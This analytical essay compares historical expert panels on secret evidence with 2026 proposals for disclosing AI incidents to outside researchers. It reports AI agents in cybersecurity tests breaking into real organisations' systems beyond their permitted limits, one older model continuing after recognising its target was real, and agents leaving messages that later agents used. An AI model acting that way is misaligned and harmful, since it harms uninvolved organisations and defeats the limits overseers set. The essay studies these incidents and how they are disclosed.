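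Neither attack works on the full cipher, so the panel's main conclusion survived seven years of public scrutiny. But the attacks came close enough to suggest either that the NSA had judged its safety margin very precisely or that the margin was thinner than the panel realised. The panel had tested Skipjack against differential cryptanalysis, which the DES tables resist. The attack on 31 rounds used a new variant of that method, which five people could hardly have been expected to invent in five weeks.

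### The bird-flu papers

In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each modified the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. In December the board recommended withholding key details in case someone used them to start a pandemic, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

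The board reversed itself in March 2012. By then the scientists had revised their papers and clarified their results. The board had also heard unpublished data about the virus in the wild and received a classified security briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some changes.

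The board published the minority's reasons, which makes this report much more useful than the Senate committee's. The majority thought the modified viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought Fouchier's viruses did appear to be both, and that his paper would therefore help someone misuse the research soon. Readers could see that the members disagreed about a specific scientific fact, which other virologists could examine once the paper came out.

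The vote count is harder to interpret. If each member had a 60% chance of being right and decided independently, a vote of 12 to 6 would have a likelihood ratio of

(0.6 / 0.4)^(12 − 6) = 1.5^6 ≈ 11

But the members had heard the same presentations and debated with each other, so the true ratio was probably far lower. They were also weighing risks against benefits, and people who agree on every fact can still weigh those differently and vote differently.

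Outsiders also can't tell how much the classified briefing mattered, because the board received several kinds of new information at once. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Richard Ebright, a biologist who opposed the research, called the decision a practical one, since much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. If he was right, the reversal was weak evidence that the papers were safe. Both papers appeared in journals within about three months, and no misuse is publicly known. The lack of known misuse doesn't by itself establish which side of the board was right, because serious misuse may have been unlikely even if the minority had the science right.

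### The Ruina panel and the Vela flash

On 22 September 1979 an ageing US satellite, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash somewhere around the South Atlantic. A nuclear explosion in the air produces a short, intense flash and then a longer one. The National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006) reports that Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, all of which later data confirmed as nuclear explosions.

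The main suspects were South Africa and Israel. President Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Israel and Egypt six months earlier. Burr and Cohen (2016) argue in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* that proof of an Israeli test could have undone the treaty and forced him to consider sanctions against Israel. His administration therefore had a strong interest in a harmless explanation.

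The CIA first consulted three outside scientists, who found the signals "consistent with detection of a nuclear explosion", according to a *Memorandum for the Files* (1979). One of them, the physicist Richard Garwin, said he would bet two to one that the signals came from a test. Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, then appointed a larger panel that included Garwin and was led by Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

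Under its charter, *Nuclear Explosion Panel*, the panel was to assess whether a nuclear explosion had occurred. Its first two specific tasks were to investigate natural causes and a satellite malfunction, and its third was to review all data that could corroborate the signal. The panel did not have to consider who might have wanted or been able to carry out a test.

In May 1980 the panel reported that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. The readings from the satellite's two light sensors were in an unusual proportion, and searches had found no convincing fallout. Some earlier non-nuclear signals had also resembled explosions. The panel suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off particles that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

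In *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (2019), Garwin reproduces a press report that the panel began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of an explosion and ended at 4 to 1 against. He calls the final odds "still quite reasonable". For the odds to shift that far, the members must have thought what they learned was 16 times as likely without an explosion as with one. Another member, Richard Muller, later said that the panel put the chance at zero and wrote "unlikely" out of politeness. Readers could not tell from the published wording whether the members meant a 20% chance or zero.

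#### The experts who disagreed

Other people with access to secret data reached different conclusions, as the National Security Archive's collection of their reports shows.

| Study | Date | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| SRI International | January 1980 | Proposed scenarios with two meteoroids would produce the signal about once in a billion years |
| Los Alamos laboratory | May 1980 | Strong evidence of a nuclear explosion |
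| Sandia laboratory | May 1980 | Fully consistent with a small nuclear explosion |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | June 1980 | The chance that a single meteoroid caused the signal was below one in 100 billion |
| Naval Research Laboratory | June 1980 | Most probably a nuclear explosion |
| Mission Research Corporation | August 1980 | An explosion was much more likely than any other cause |

Most of these studies relied on the same record from one satellite, so they are not six independent confirmations. The tiny probabilities are less decisive than they look, because they apply only to particular kinds of meteoroid collision, and an old satellite can produce odd signals for reasons nobody has thought of. To compare the explanations, an analyst would need to know how often Vela satellites recorded convincing double flashes without an explosion, and the experts disagree about that too. Muller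 said double pulses were common, while the Swedish physicist Lars-Erik De Geer said every good one had been nuclear.

Scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory analysed underwater sound recordings and traced a signal to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, which belong to South Africa. Like the wind records from Sverdlovsk, the recordings came from a source independent of the disputed observation. The laboratory briefed the panel but finished its 300-page report only after the panel had reported. Garwin wrote in 2019 that he wished the panel had seen the laboratory's report.

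In *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, Cohen and Burr describe a 2019 conference where surviving officials and scientists discussed the case. Muller recalled that the panel had written a long supplement after a second briefing from the Navy's scientists, but the supplement was still classified and the organisers could not find a copy. The Navy's report was also classified. None of the participants could say for certain what had caused the flash.

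#### Whether the panel was independent

The panel's critics suspected political influence. An official at the Defense Intelligence Agency called its report a "whitewash", and Ruina and Press were old friends from MIT. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb. Muller found the idea of pressure laughable, and Garwin wrote that he and the members he knew well would have resigned rather than slant their findings.

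Even if everyone was honest, its task could still have biased the panel. Jerry Mullins, a weapons laboratory analyst, recalled asking Ruina in 1985 why the panel had not given probabilities for all the explanations. Ruina replied that his job was "to see if there was any other explanation". Muller objected that Ruina's answer did not represent the other members' views, and the panel's charter was indeed broader. But if Ruina saw his job that way, the panel was likely to find another explanation whether or not a bomb had gone off.

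Suppose such a panel would report "probably not nuclear" 80% of the time if there was no nuclear explosion and 50% of the time if there was one. An outsider who initially thought an explosion was 80% likely should then lower that estimate only to 71%, although the panel's members lowered theirs to 20%. The estimates differ so much because the members had seen the data, while the outsider had seen only a conclusion that the panel might well have reached even if there had been an explosion.

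A finding is more persuasive when it goes against the suspicions of the government that asked for it. In 1997 US officials suspected that a tremor in the Arctic was a secret Russian nuclear test. The CIA's director convened an independent panel, and the agency then announced that the tremor had not been a nuclear explosion, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). It had come from beneath the sea about 130 kilometres from the test site, a location outsiders could check against civilian earthquake records.

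### Special advocates and standing advisers

Courts have dealt with the problem of independence by appointing someone to argue the other side. When a British court hears secret evidence against a person, it may exclude that person and their lawyer. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate then challenges the evidence on the person's behalf. Britain introduced the system in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security. In the United States, the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance can appoint cleared lawyers to argue for privacy and civil liberties.

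A special advocate doesn't need to be neutral, because the government's lawyers argue the other side and a judge decides. But after reading the secret evidence, the advocate normally can't discuss it with the person it concerns. If the file says the person met a spy on a certain day, the advocate can't ask them where they were that day. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions.

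JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government since 1960, is independent in another way because its members, who hold clearances, choose new members themselves and have careers elsewhere. An agency therefore can't fill the group with sympathisers for one inquiry, as it could with a temporary panel. But agencies choose the questions, pay for the studies and can stop paying. The Defense Department ended its contract with JASON in 2019, although the agency responsible for nuclear weapons stepped in to keep the group going.

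### Objections to relying on cleared outsiders

Critics worry that reviewers will come to serve the agencies they review. The people best able to judge a secret cipher or weapon have often worked with the agency that made it, and they may need its goodwill to keep their clearances. Excluding all of them would leave a panel that, like the Senate committee's staff, could not judge the technical argument for itself. The Skipjack panel partly addressed this problem by asking Hellman, a known critic, to suggest tests, which he could do without seeing the cipher. Agencies could also let their critics nominate some of a panel's members.

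Even an independent panel depends on what the agency shows it. Suppose an agency has ten files, two of them troubling, and lets the panel see five. The agency could choose five that leave out both troubling ones, whereas a panel picking five at random would have a 78% chance of seeing at least one. But the panel would have to pick from a list the agency writes, which may be incomplete. Members can make omissions riskier for the agency by interviewing junior staff and by publishing how many of their requests it refused.

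Secrecy rules also limit what members can say afterwards. While the Ruina panel was working, the White House would not confirm who was on it and asked members not to comment. Hershberg reports in *Panel Still Considering Alternatives To Nuclear Blast Off S. Africa Coast* that after the Washington Post said the panel had ruled out almost every cause except an explosion, one member said the story seemed "backwards" and refused to say more. This left the public with a leak and a partial denial. It would help to agree before the work starts that each member may publish a probability and a short unclassified dissent.

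Members can also resign, and officials can't easily keep that secret if the panel's membership is public. Suppose each of eight members would have a 30% chance of resigning in public if officials told them what to conclude. If they decided independently, the chance that nobody resigned would be only 6%. A panel that finishes without resignations has therefore probably not been told what to conclude. It may still have been given a badly chosen question, because members accept the question when they join.

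Officials can also cite a panel's findings to support claims the panel never examined. In 1993 a supporter of the Clipper chip could truthfully say that five experts had studied Skipjack and found no serious weakness. But those experts had not yet evaluated the chips, the agencies that would hold the keys, or the feature that Blaze defeated in 1994.

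## Proposals for disclosing AI incidents to safety researchers

Governments convened the Skipjack and Ruina panels to settle one dispute each. AI incidents have become common enough to need permanent disclosure channels, and several existed by late 2026. Most carry information to a government office or to other companies. Independent safety researchers, who could check whether the same kind of incident might happen elsewhere, mostly see only what the recipients choose to publish.

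### Who learns what in late 2026

#### Government testing institutes

The United States and Britain each have a government institute that tests AI models, sometimes before release. The American one, part of the Commerce Department and now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), used to publish reports on what leading models could do. On 10 June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the administration had told CAISSI to stop. The article appeared two days before the order against Anthropic's models, so the lack of a CAISSI report on the Fable jailbreak is hardly evidence about the jailbreak.

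CAISSI had not resumed publishing by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries an Associated Press story. It had no permanent head, and its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the government had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report from The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there. Critics worry that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring the center more money and influence. Neither outcome would help outside researchers unless CAISSI started publishing again.

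Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) still publishes. In the summer of 2026, it released a long account of how one of its own tests went wrong, within about nine days of discovering the problem.

#### Agreements between companies

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to tell each other about flaws that could undermine safety or security, unauthorised access to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in late 2025 that it was unclear how the companies were using the agreement. Even if the agreement works well, it covers sharing with competitors, not with independent researchers.

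The European Union's code of practice for AI developers has firmer deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign it must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks. They must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports also go to the authorities.

#### The June vetting order and the August framework

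The White House order of 2 June 2026 has the NSA's director decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could include independent researchers but doesn't entitle them to see the assessments.

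Officials finished the rules for the voluntary part by early August but did not publish them. The June order classifies the tests and the threshold for covered models, but not these rules. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Secrecy law therefore does not explain why officials withheld the rules, although they may still have had security reasons. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) raises the possibility that officials did not want input from outside researchers and experts.

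*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes parts of the framework, citing unnamed people briefed on it. They said it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) also reports the missing definitions, citing a person familiar with the briefing who may have been one of Axios' sources.

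Investigators would want those logs if a model misbehaved during a review, but none of the reported terms gives outsiders a right to see them. The framework was still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

#### State reporting laws

California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Developers must alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

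California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It mostly covers events that cause death, injury or a catastrophe, along with some cases where a model deceives its developer. If a model broke into a company's computers during a test without hurting anyone, the incident might not qualify.

| Channel | Who sees the details | What independent researchers get |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Commerce Department, and reportedly the White House | No public reports since about June 2026 |
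| AISI | British government and the developers | Reports that the institute chooses to publish |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Unclear |
| June vetting order | NSA, other agencies and some developers | Assessments "as appropriate" |
| State laws | State officials | In California, anonymised summaries from 2027 |

### What the open accounts of July and August let outsiders check

In July and August 2026, several organisations described tests in which AI models exceeded their permitted limits and reached real computer systems. These accounts were voluntary and incomplete, but they were much more useful to outsiders than anything officials released about the June order.

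Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the first to disclose the incident. In mid-July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It didn't know which model was responsible, and it later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI said that the models were its own and that it had been testing their hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. The two companies had separate records and different interests, so their agreement is better evidence than two statements from OpenAI would be. Their accounts became less independent once they began investigating together.

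OpenAI (2026) then added dated updates. On 28 July it disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on other services during the same incident. Readers of only the first version would have thought that Hugging Face was the only outside organisation affected. On 29 July OpenAI announced that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings and the terms of their engagement. Readers will need those terms to judge whether the reviewers could have found anything embarrassing.

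#### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

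Because Anthropic published both numbers, anyone can work out the rate:

6 / 141,006 ≈ 0.004%, or about one run in 23,500

This measured frequency may be too low if the review missed some cases, and it applies only to tests of this kind. But few such measurements exist for AI incidents.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so the lack of complaints from victims was poor evidence that the tests were staying within their limits.

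Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a fault in the model's own aims or judgement. A reader can accept every fact in Anthropic's account and still think this label is flattering, because some of those facts suggest that the model's judgement mattered. In all four runs of one incident, an older model recognised that its target was real and carried on. In another incident, a newer model stopped when it realised that its target was real.

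#### AISI's figures

AISI's *Incident Report* gives enough detail for a similar check. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

These totals are a poor way to compare the models, because one run can produce many actions. The report also gives the number of runs for each model. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's:

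| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |

Even this overstates how much is known about the difference. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. Most of the actions also belonged to one connected line of activity, and readers know these details only because AISI included them.

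Some commentators asked whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' tools, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But AISI's account includes admissions that a publicist would probably have cut, namely that the institute misconfigured the task in some runs and had no live monitoring designed for the test. GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place, also confirmed that the agents had broken its rules.

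#### Counting the same failure twice

Meta and OpenAI disclosed further incidents in early August. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* traces these and Anthropic's to test environments run by one company, Irregular. Without that information, a reader could easily have counted them as three separate failures of test security. The Hugging Face breach did not involve Irregular.

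Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the disclosures that followed Anthropic's all concerned the same issue, from a single test scenario. Someone estimating how often test environments fail should therefore count that issue once. But Irregular had an interest in keeping the count low, and its account doesn't quite match Anthropic's, which describes three different scenarios. Irregular may have been referring only to the scenario that its customers shared. Because both accounts are public, outsiders can at least notice the mismatch and ask about it.

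Public accounts of incidents also help correct press errors. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, describes the Hugging Face incident as a hack by models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's account attributes it to OpenAI's models alone, and Anthropic's three incidents were separate.

When a company published less, readers could not tell what had happened. The Information reported that Meta's model had altered another company's internal systems. ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta had not confirmed this or released a full report, so the claim remained unconfirmed, like the one in the June dispute.

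### Proposals for wider disclosure

Several proposals would send more reports to the federal government. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas has introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act covering high-risk incidents, according to PYMNTS. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to set up a national reporting system. The group argues that existing public databases, including the OECD's, are too limited in scope and reliability for government use. The OECD's entry on the Mythos test contradicts itself, which supports that complaint.

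The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined in November, would go somewhat further. Johnson reports that it would make companies publish safety frameworks and set up channels for working with outside researchers, and would impose civil penalties for violations. At a hearing on 2 December, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, asked Congress to give independent evaluators enough access to verify that safeguards work.

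Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, answered that Congress should first find out where existing laws fall short, because the technology may have changed entirely by the time a new law takes effect. His objection to new rules for companies is weaker against proposals that the government disclose more of what it already knows.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight under a civilian-led framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, told reporters that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan. But a civilian agency can be secretive too, as CAISSI was when it stopped publishing.

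#### Clearances and a standing panel

The Department of Homeland Security could sponsor security clearances for independent safety researchers at universities and nonprofits, as it already does for some employees of companies that run critical infrastructure. It would have to start before an incident, because getting a clearance often takes months.

Cleared researchers would be less free to publish. People who have read the most sensitive intelligence must normally submit their later writing on the subject for official review. A researcher who spent one afternoon with the Mythos logs might then have to submit every article about AI and hacking, including those based on public tests. The public could lose a good independent critic in exchange for a few agency-approved sentences. Researchers who specialise in public evidence may therefore do more good by staying uncleared.

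A standing panel would limit this burden to a few people. Its members would already have clearances, so they could start within days. They would also see ordinary cases, not just famous ones. After reviewing 50 restrictions, the panel could report how many were mistaken, which nobody can estimate from the handful that became scandals. But its approval would be informative only if it had the access, remit and freedom to object. The reported terms of Moran's bill and the SAFE AI Act include neither a standing panel nor clearances for researchers.

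#### An accident-investigation board

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016. His model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States. That board can subpoena records, and it usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month and a full one after a year or two. Courts can't use its conclusions about an accident's cause in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight those conclusions.

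The closest equivalent in computer security was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up under a May 2021 order from President Biden. Its members were government officials and outside experts, many from technology companies. It completed three reviews.

In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems. That September Microsoft published what it believed was the cause. In November it told the US Cyber Safety Review Board that this explanation was inaccurate, but it didn't correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Without those questions, the public might have relied on the wrong explanation for much longer. The board's report, published the next month, concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

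The board was also weak. It had no subpoena power, so companies could decline to cooperate. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies had entered government networks, but it reviewed a software flaw instead and never produced a SolarWinds report. Some members worked for competitors of the companies under review and had to recuse themselves. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies.

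An AI board would therefore need legal powers and protection from the officials it might investigate. The transport board's members have fixed terms, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. These rules did not stop President Trump from dismissing the board's vice chairman in May 2025.

Investigators can't rerun an AI incident unless someone has kept the exact version of the model, its safeguards, the prompts and the logs. Even then, the model may respond differently, because its outputs usually involve some randomness. Developers would have to preserve this material from the day of an incident. The EU code partly requires this by making companies keep incident records for at least five years.

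#### A sharing centre for the industry

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banking, electricity and other industries already have such centres, through which members warn each other about attacks. The White House order of June 2026 added a related clearinghouse, in which agencies and companies coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches.

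Members of a sharing centre can get a warning within hours, which is often what matters most to a company under attack. They share information because they trust each other to keep it private. If the centre let independent researchers join, some companies would probably report less. A centre could still publish counts, such as how many members had seen a model get out of a test environment in the past quarter, without identifying anyone.

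#### Protected whistleblowing

California's law protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to a manager, the state attorney general or federal authorities. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report AI dangers or security flaws to regulators or Congress, even if they have signed confidentiality agreements.

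These protections don't let anyone publish classified information. A separate 1998 law lets intelligence staff take an urgent complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence initially withheld such a complaint, about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, even though the inspector general had found it credible.

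Researchers would learn about an AI incident through whistleblowing only if a committee or regulator chose to publish something. Whistleblowing may still make officials more honest when they disclose incidents through other channels, since they have more reason not to leave things out if they know junior staff can safely contradict them.

#### Unclassified summaries with release dates

Agencies could publish a short unclassified summary of each serious incident and set a date for opening the full file. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires something similar for significant opinions of the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. The government must review these opinions for release and publish a summary of any it can't release.

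A summary can mislead by leaving out doubts, as the public version of the Iraq estimate did. A summary would be more trustworthy if an outsider who had read the file confirmed that it included the file's main doubts and disagreements.

Release dates can also slip. A 1992 law required the government to release all its records on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017 unless the president certified that releasing them would be too harmful. Trump and then Biden postponed part of the release, and thousands of pages stayed secret until 2025. A rule on disclosing AI incidents could make delay harder by requiring officials to justify each withheld passage to someone outside the agency.

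### Fingerprinting a sealed report

If a report stays secret for years, readers may suspect that officials rewrote it before releasing it. A cryptographic fingerprint can rule that out. It is a short string of characters computed from a file by a mathematical procedure called a hash function. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from its fingerprint.

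An agency would use it like this:

1. It finishes the report and adds a long random number to the file.
2. It computes the fingerprint and publishes it in a dated place that it doesn't control, such as several newspapers.
3. Years later, it releases the file, including the random number.
4. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again and compare it with the published one.

Without the random number, outsiders could guess the contents of a simple report and check their guesses against the fingerprint. Suppose they know that a one-line report reads "The model got into N of 300 systems". They could compute the fingerprint for each of the 301 possible values of N and see which matches. A 256-bit random number makes this impractical, because they would have to guess that too.

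To cheat, an agency would need two different reports with the same fingerprint, so that it could later release whichever was more convenient. For SHA-256, the best known general method takes about 2^128 attempts. A machine making 10^21 attempts a second would need

2^128 / 10^21 ≈ 3.4 × 10^17 seconds

which is about 11 billion years. But hash functions can fail as mathematicians find better attacks. An earlier one, SHA-1, became a US standard in 1995, and researchers in Amsterdam and at Google produced two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint in 2017. That took 22 years, less than the 25 for which officials can classify a sensitive file. An agency could protect itself by publishing fingerprints from two unrelated functions.

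Redactions cause another problem, because a report with blacked-out lines won't match the fingerprint of the full version. The agency can solve this by fingerprinting each paragraph separately, with its own random number, and then fingerprinting the list of results. If it later releases 90 of 100 paragraphs, along with the fingerprints of the 10 it withholds, readers can check that the 90 are unaltered and that exactly 10 are missing.

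A match proves only that the file existed when the fingerprint appeared and that nobody has changed it since. The report could have been false from the start or left out the most important log. The officials who made the decision may never have read it. The agency could also call a jailbreak serious in one sealed report and trivial in another, then open whichever turned out better. A public register that allowed only one numbered fingerprint per incident would make this harder, though not impossible.

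Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of a classified file doesn't force anyone to release the file. Until the file is released, the fingerprint should hardly change an outsider's beliefs, except that officials have more reason to write carefully if they expect the file to actually be released on a set date.

### What secrecy protects

If an incident exposes an unpatched flaw in widely used software, a detailed report can show attackers how to exploit it. The danger falls as organisations install the fix. Suppose 10,000 organisations use the software, and each day 5% of those still exposed install the patch. After 30 days about 2,100 remain exposed, and after 90 days about 100:

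10,000 × 0.95^30 ≈ 2,146

10,000 × 0.95^90 ≈ 99

This is a good reason to withhold technical details for weeks or months, but seldom for 25 years. For example, OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and that it had told that company. It named the product a week later.

Other secrets stay sensitive for longer. A jailbreak may work on several developers' models, and some developers may never fix it. An intelligence report can expose a human source decades later. Secrecy can also protect victims. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked, and at first promised to release only one, lightly redacted. It planned to give METR all of them so that an independent group could check the company's account without making the details public. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance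 on how to share such evidence, because otherwise the parties have to negotiate during an emergency.

The harm from disclosing an incident usually comes from revealing the method, so a report can often give the numbers and omit the instructions. AISI could report that 10 of 122 runs went wrong without explaining how to reproduce them. For classified networks, even a number may be sensitive, since learning that 290 of 300 systems were vulnerable would encourage an enemy to attack.

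| Proposal | What outsiders would learn | How soon | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared researchers | Conclusions that officials allow them to publish | Weeks, if already cleared | Whatever they have read |
| Standing cleared panel | A finding, with probabilities and dissents | Weeks | The same, but through fewer people |
| Investigation board | Causes, a timeline and corrections to earlier accounts | About a month for a first report, a year or more for the full one | Technical details left in the report |
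| Sharing centre | Perhaps counts; the details go to members | Hours for members, months for others | Flaws, through any careless member |
| Protected whistleblowing | What Congress or a regulator publishes | Unpredictable | Little, if staff use the official channels |
| Summary with a release date | Main findings first, the full file later | Weeks, then years | Hints about sources |
| Fingerprint alone | Nothing until the file opens | The same day | Nothing, if it includes a random number |

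### The June order before an investigation board

An independent board with subpoena power and investigators with security clearances would help most with the June order, because many of the disputes are about calls, emails and logs. It would have to be outside the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House, which all took part in the events. If it had worked as fast as the transport board, its first report would have come out in mid-July, too late to affect an order that lasted 18 days but early enough to inform the debate about the August framework.

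| Disputed point | Evidence the board would need | What it could probably publish |
|---|---|---|
| What officials asked of Anthropic before 1 p.m. on 12 June | Phone records, notes and interviews | Nearly everything |
| Whether the government had asked Amazon to test Fable | Emails and meeting records | The answer, with dates |
| How far the jailbreak could go | A saved copy of Fable 5 with its original safeguards | Results by type of request, without the prompts |
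| Whether officials had more than Amazon's report | The government's file as it stood on 12 June | Yes or no, and the general kind of evidence |
| Whether a group linked to China used the jailbreak | Anthropic's account logs and the intelligence reports | A probability and a level of confidence |
| Why the government lifted the order | Tests of Anthropic's new filter and drafts of any deal | The test results and most of the terms |

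The board could settle the first two points within weeks, with little risk to national security. The third would take new experiments. The board's testers would try the technique on many kinds of request and compare the answers with those other public models gave without a jailbreak. The comparison would do much to resolve the argument between Anthropic, which called the results minor, and the officials who feared what else the model could do.

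A fingerprint would have helped with the fourth point. If the Commerce Department had published one for its evidence file on 12 June, officials couldn't have strengthened the file with material they found later. The board would still have to ask which officials had read the file.

Even the board might not be able to tell whether the claim about China is true. Anthropic's logs could show suspicious accounts, but users can hide their location, so clean logs wouldn't rule the claim out. If the suspicion came from a single informant, the board could say so without naming them, and readers would know to treat Semafor's story cautiously.

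Records are least likely to settle whether officials wanted to punish Anthropic. An email mentioning the quarrel with the Pentagon would be strong evidence of a political motive. But officials with that motive would have good reason not to write it down, so the absence of such an email would make the motive only slightly less likely. Even if the board interviewed them under oath, its members might agree on every call and document but still disagree about why the order was issued.
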